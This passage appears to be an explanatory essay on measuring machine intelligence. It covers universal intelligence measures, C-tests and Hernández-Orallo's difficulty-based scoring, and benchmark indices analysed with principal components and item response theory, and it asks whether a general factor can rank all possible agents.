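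Their main complaint was the choice of environments. Simple patterns were the most common, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player, so rich interaction was impossible. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) adds that the exercises were independent of one another, so people couldn't use what they had learned in one to do better in the next. The exercises also lacked noise and social behaviour.

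The experiment didn't test any of these plausible explanations. The argument also relies on a ranking that the researchers already accepted. It is normal to check a new instrument against a known result, such as by putting a thermometer in boiling water. But if researchers reject every test that fails to put people well above Q-learning, they can never learn from a test that they were wrong about the gap.

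Legg and Hutter had already suggested that people might not score very well on their measure. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns in these exercises suit algorithms better than people. They also objected that the exercises came from a small, restricted set of environments, so the result is weak evidence about the universal measure itself.

### Measuring by difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo, one of the team, had already helped to devise a different kind of test in the 1990s. The C-test asks for the next letter in a series:

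- a, d, g, j, … (the answer is m)
- a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (the answer is g, because the series alternates between a, c, e, g and a, z, y, x)

The difficulty of a series is the length of a program that generates it plus the logarithm of the number of steps the program takes, using the program that makes this total smallest. The two examples have difficulties of 9 and 12. People did worse on harder series, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. But other researchers then showed that fairly simple programs could do well on IQ tests, so a good result doesn't mean the same thing for a program as for a person.

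*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) extends the idea to tasks in which an agent acts. A program that generates a letter series also solves it, but a complex environment can have a very simple solution. Suppose a lamp lights whenever the agent presses R, and its colour follows a record of a million coin tosses. The environment takes about a million bits to describe, so Legg and Hutter give it almost no weight, yet "always press R" is a perfect policy.

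He therefore measures difficulty by the solution. The difficulty of a task μ is

h(μ) = the length of the shortest policy program whose expected result in μ is at least 1 − ε

where results range from 0 to 1 and ε is the shortfall the tester is willing to accept. The lamp with the changing colours is then an easy task.

For each difficulty, the tester works out the share of tasks an agent can do, then adds up these shares. Suppose agent C can do every task of difficulty 1 to 4 and nothing harder, while agent D can do half the tasks at each difficulty from 1 to 8.

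| Weight given to each difficulty | C's score | D's score |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1/2 and halves with each level | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| The same for every level | 4 | 4 |
| In proportion to the difficulty | 10 | 18 |

Hernández-Orallo argues that a tester would normally give hard tasks at least as much weight as easy ones, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gives them less. The sum over all difficulty levels stays finite even if every level has equal weight, because an agent can't do tasks whose difficulty exceeds the length of its own program. For example, an agent with an 80-bit program can't do a task of difficulty 81. If it could, its program would be a shorter solution, and the task's difficulty would be 80 or less.

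On this measure, if a learning program of 1,000 bits can learn to play chess acceptably during the test, the difficulty of chess is at most 1,000, however much computation the learning takes. The learner's total score can't exceed 1,000, while a longer program could score higher. Hernández-Orallo considers including computing time in the difficulty, as the C-test does. But then a short program that runs for a very long time can do extremely difficult tasks, so the tester again needs either weights that shrink or a maximum difficulty. He suggests that a maximum of about 200 bits would be more than enough in practice, since searching all policies of that length is hopeless without prior knowledge.

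The choice of reference machine still matters. Infinitely many tasks can have the same difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo weights them by the length of their programs, which depends on the machine. The lengths of the policies depend on it too. His method adds a profile for each agent that shows at which difficulties it succeeds, which a single average would hide.

It also takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo replies that this work is worth doing in advance to get a few informative tasks, as designers of human intelligence tests do, instead of making agents work through thousands of useless ones.

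### From random programs to chosen tests

Another option is to use tasks that people care about. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose drawing games at random from a language for describing games. They accept that this introduces a bias, and choose games because games are quick to run and interest many people. Each agent gets a fixed amount of time and decides when to stop practising and start the scored part. They reject dividing an agent's reward by the time it uses, because an agent that acted at random extremely fast could then score very high.

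Evaluators of current AI systems mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as programming or mathematics. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

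### How many scores become one

One common way to look for a single factor behind many test scores is principal component analysis:

1. Rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and the same spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. This is the first component.
3. Work out what share of the total variance in the scores this component explains.

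If there are n benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component weights them all equally and explains a share of

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, the first principal component explains 82% of the total variance. With a correlation of 0.3 it explains 37%, and with no correlation it explains 10%, the same as any single benchmark.

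The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. It might separate models that are better at programming from models that are better at mathematics. Two models with the same general score can differ widely on the second component, and a ranking by the first alone leaves this out.

Another method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts that the model's score on the benchmark will be

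1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is a positive number that says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit above it should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the known scores. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, provided there is enough overlap to link them.

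A benchmark is difficult here if the models in the sample do badly on it, regardless of the length of its shortest solution. This differs from Hernández-Orallo's definition of difficulty.

This method always produces a total order because the formula assumes one. If one model has a higher C than another, the formula predicts that it will score higher on every benchmark, and any contrary result counts as error. Large errors would be a reason to reject the assumption, but the method would still produce a ranking. The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. So although a model at 174 is ahead of one at 169, it makes no sense to call it 3% more capable.

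### Why a common factor doesn't order all possible agents

Correlations between test scores depend on which agents take the tests. Here are invented scores for six models on two tests. A to D are successive versions of one design, and E and F are specialists.

| Model | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 9 |

Among A, B, C and D, the correlation between the two tests is 0.89. The first component explains 95% of the variance and is a sensible measure of these four models' general ability. Adding E and F lowers the correlation to −0.32. The first component still explains 66% of the variance, but it now measures how much better a model is at one test than at the other, so it is no longer a general factor.

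Existing AI systems are more like A to D than like a random selection of possible agents. Their developers use similar training data and methods, and most want to build products useful for many kinds of work. Newer models also tend to be built with more computing power and better data, which improves many abilities together. This alone can produce a strong correlation between those abilities. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children because both increase with age, but this doesn't mean that they measure the same thing or that adults with larger feet know more words.

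The choice of tests matters in a similar way. Suppose an index has nine programming benchmarks, each with a correlation of 0.8 with the others, and one test of handling objects that is uncorrelated with all of them. The first component explains 74% of the variance and gives the object-handling test no weight. This component measures only programming, but readers could easily mistake it for general ability. People choose benchmarks partly because current models can make some progress on them, which leaves out abilities that no current model has.

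A general factor is still useful. If a new model is built with methods similar to those used for earlier models and does well on half of the usual benchmarks, the factor is a good reason to expect it to do well on the rest. But this prediction depends on the new model resembling the earlier ones, so it gives little guidance about an agent of an entirely different design.

The agent with two buttons and a lamp is an extreme case. Suppose we choose its policies by tossing a coin for every possible history, and test each one for 100 presses in *Right*, where R lights the lamp, and for 100 presses in *Left*, where L does. The first press succeeds in exactly one of the two environments. After that, the agent has seen different things in each, so separate coin tosses determine what it does. The correlation between the two scores is therefore only −0.01. No general factor appears when all policies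 count equally, just as no method wins on average in the no free lunch theorems, which count all problems equally. If we tested only agents that learn from reward, some faster than others, the faster learners would score higher in both environments and the general factor would reappear.
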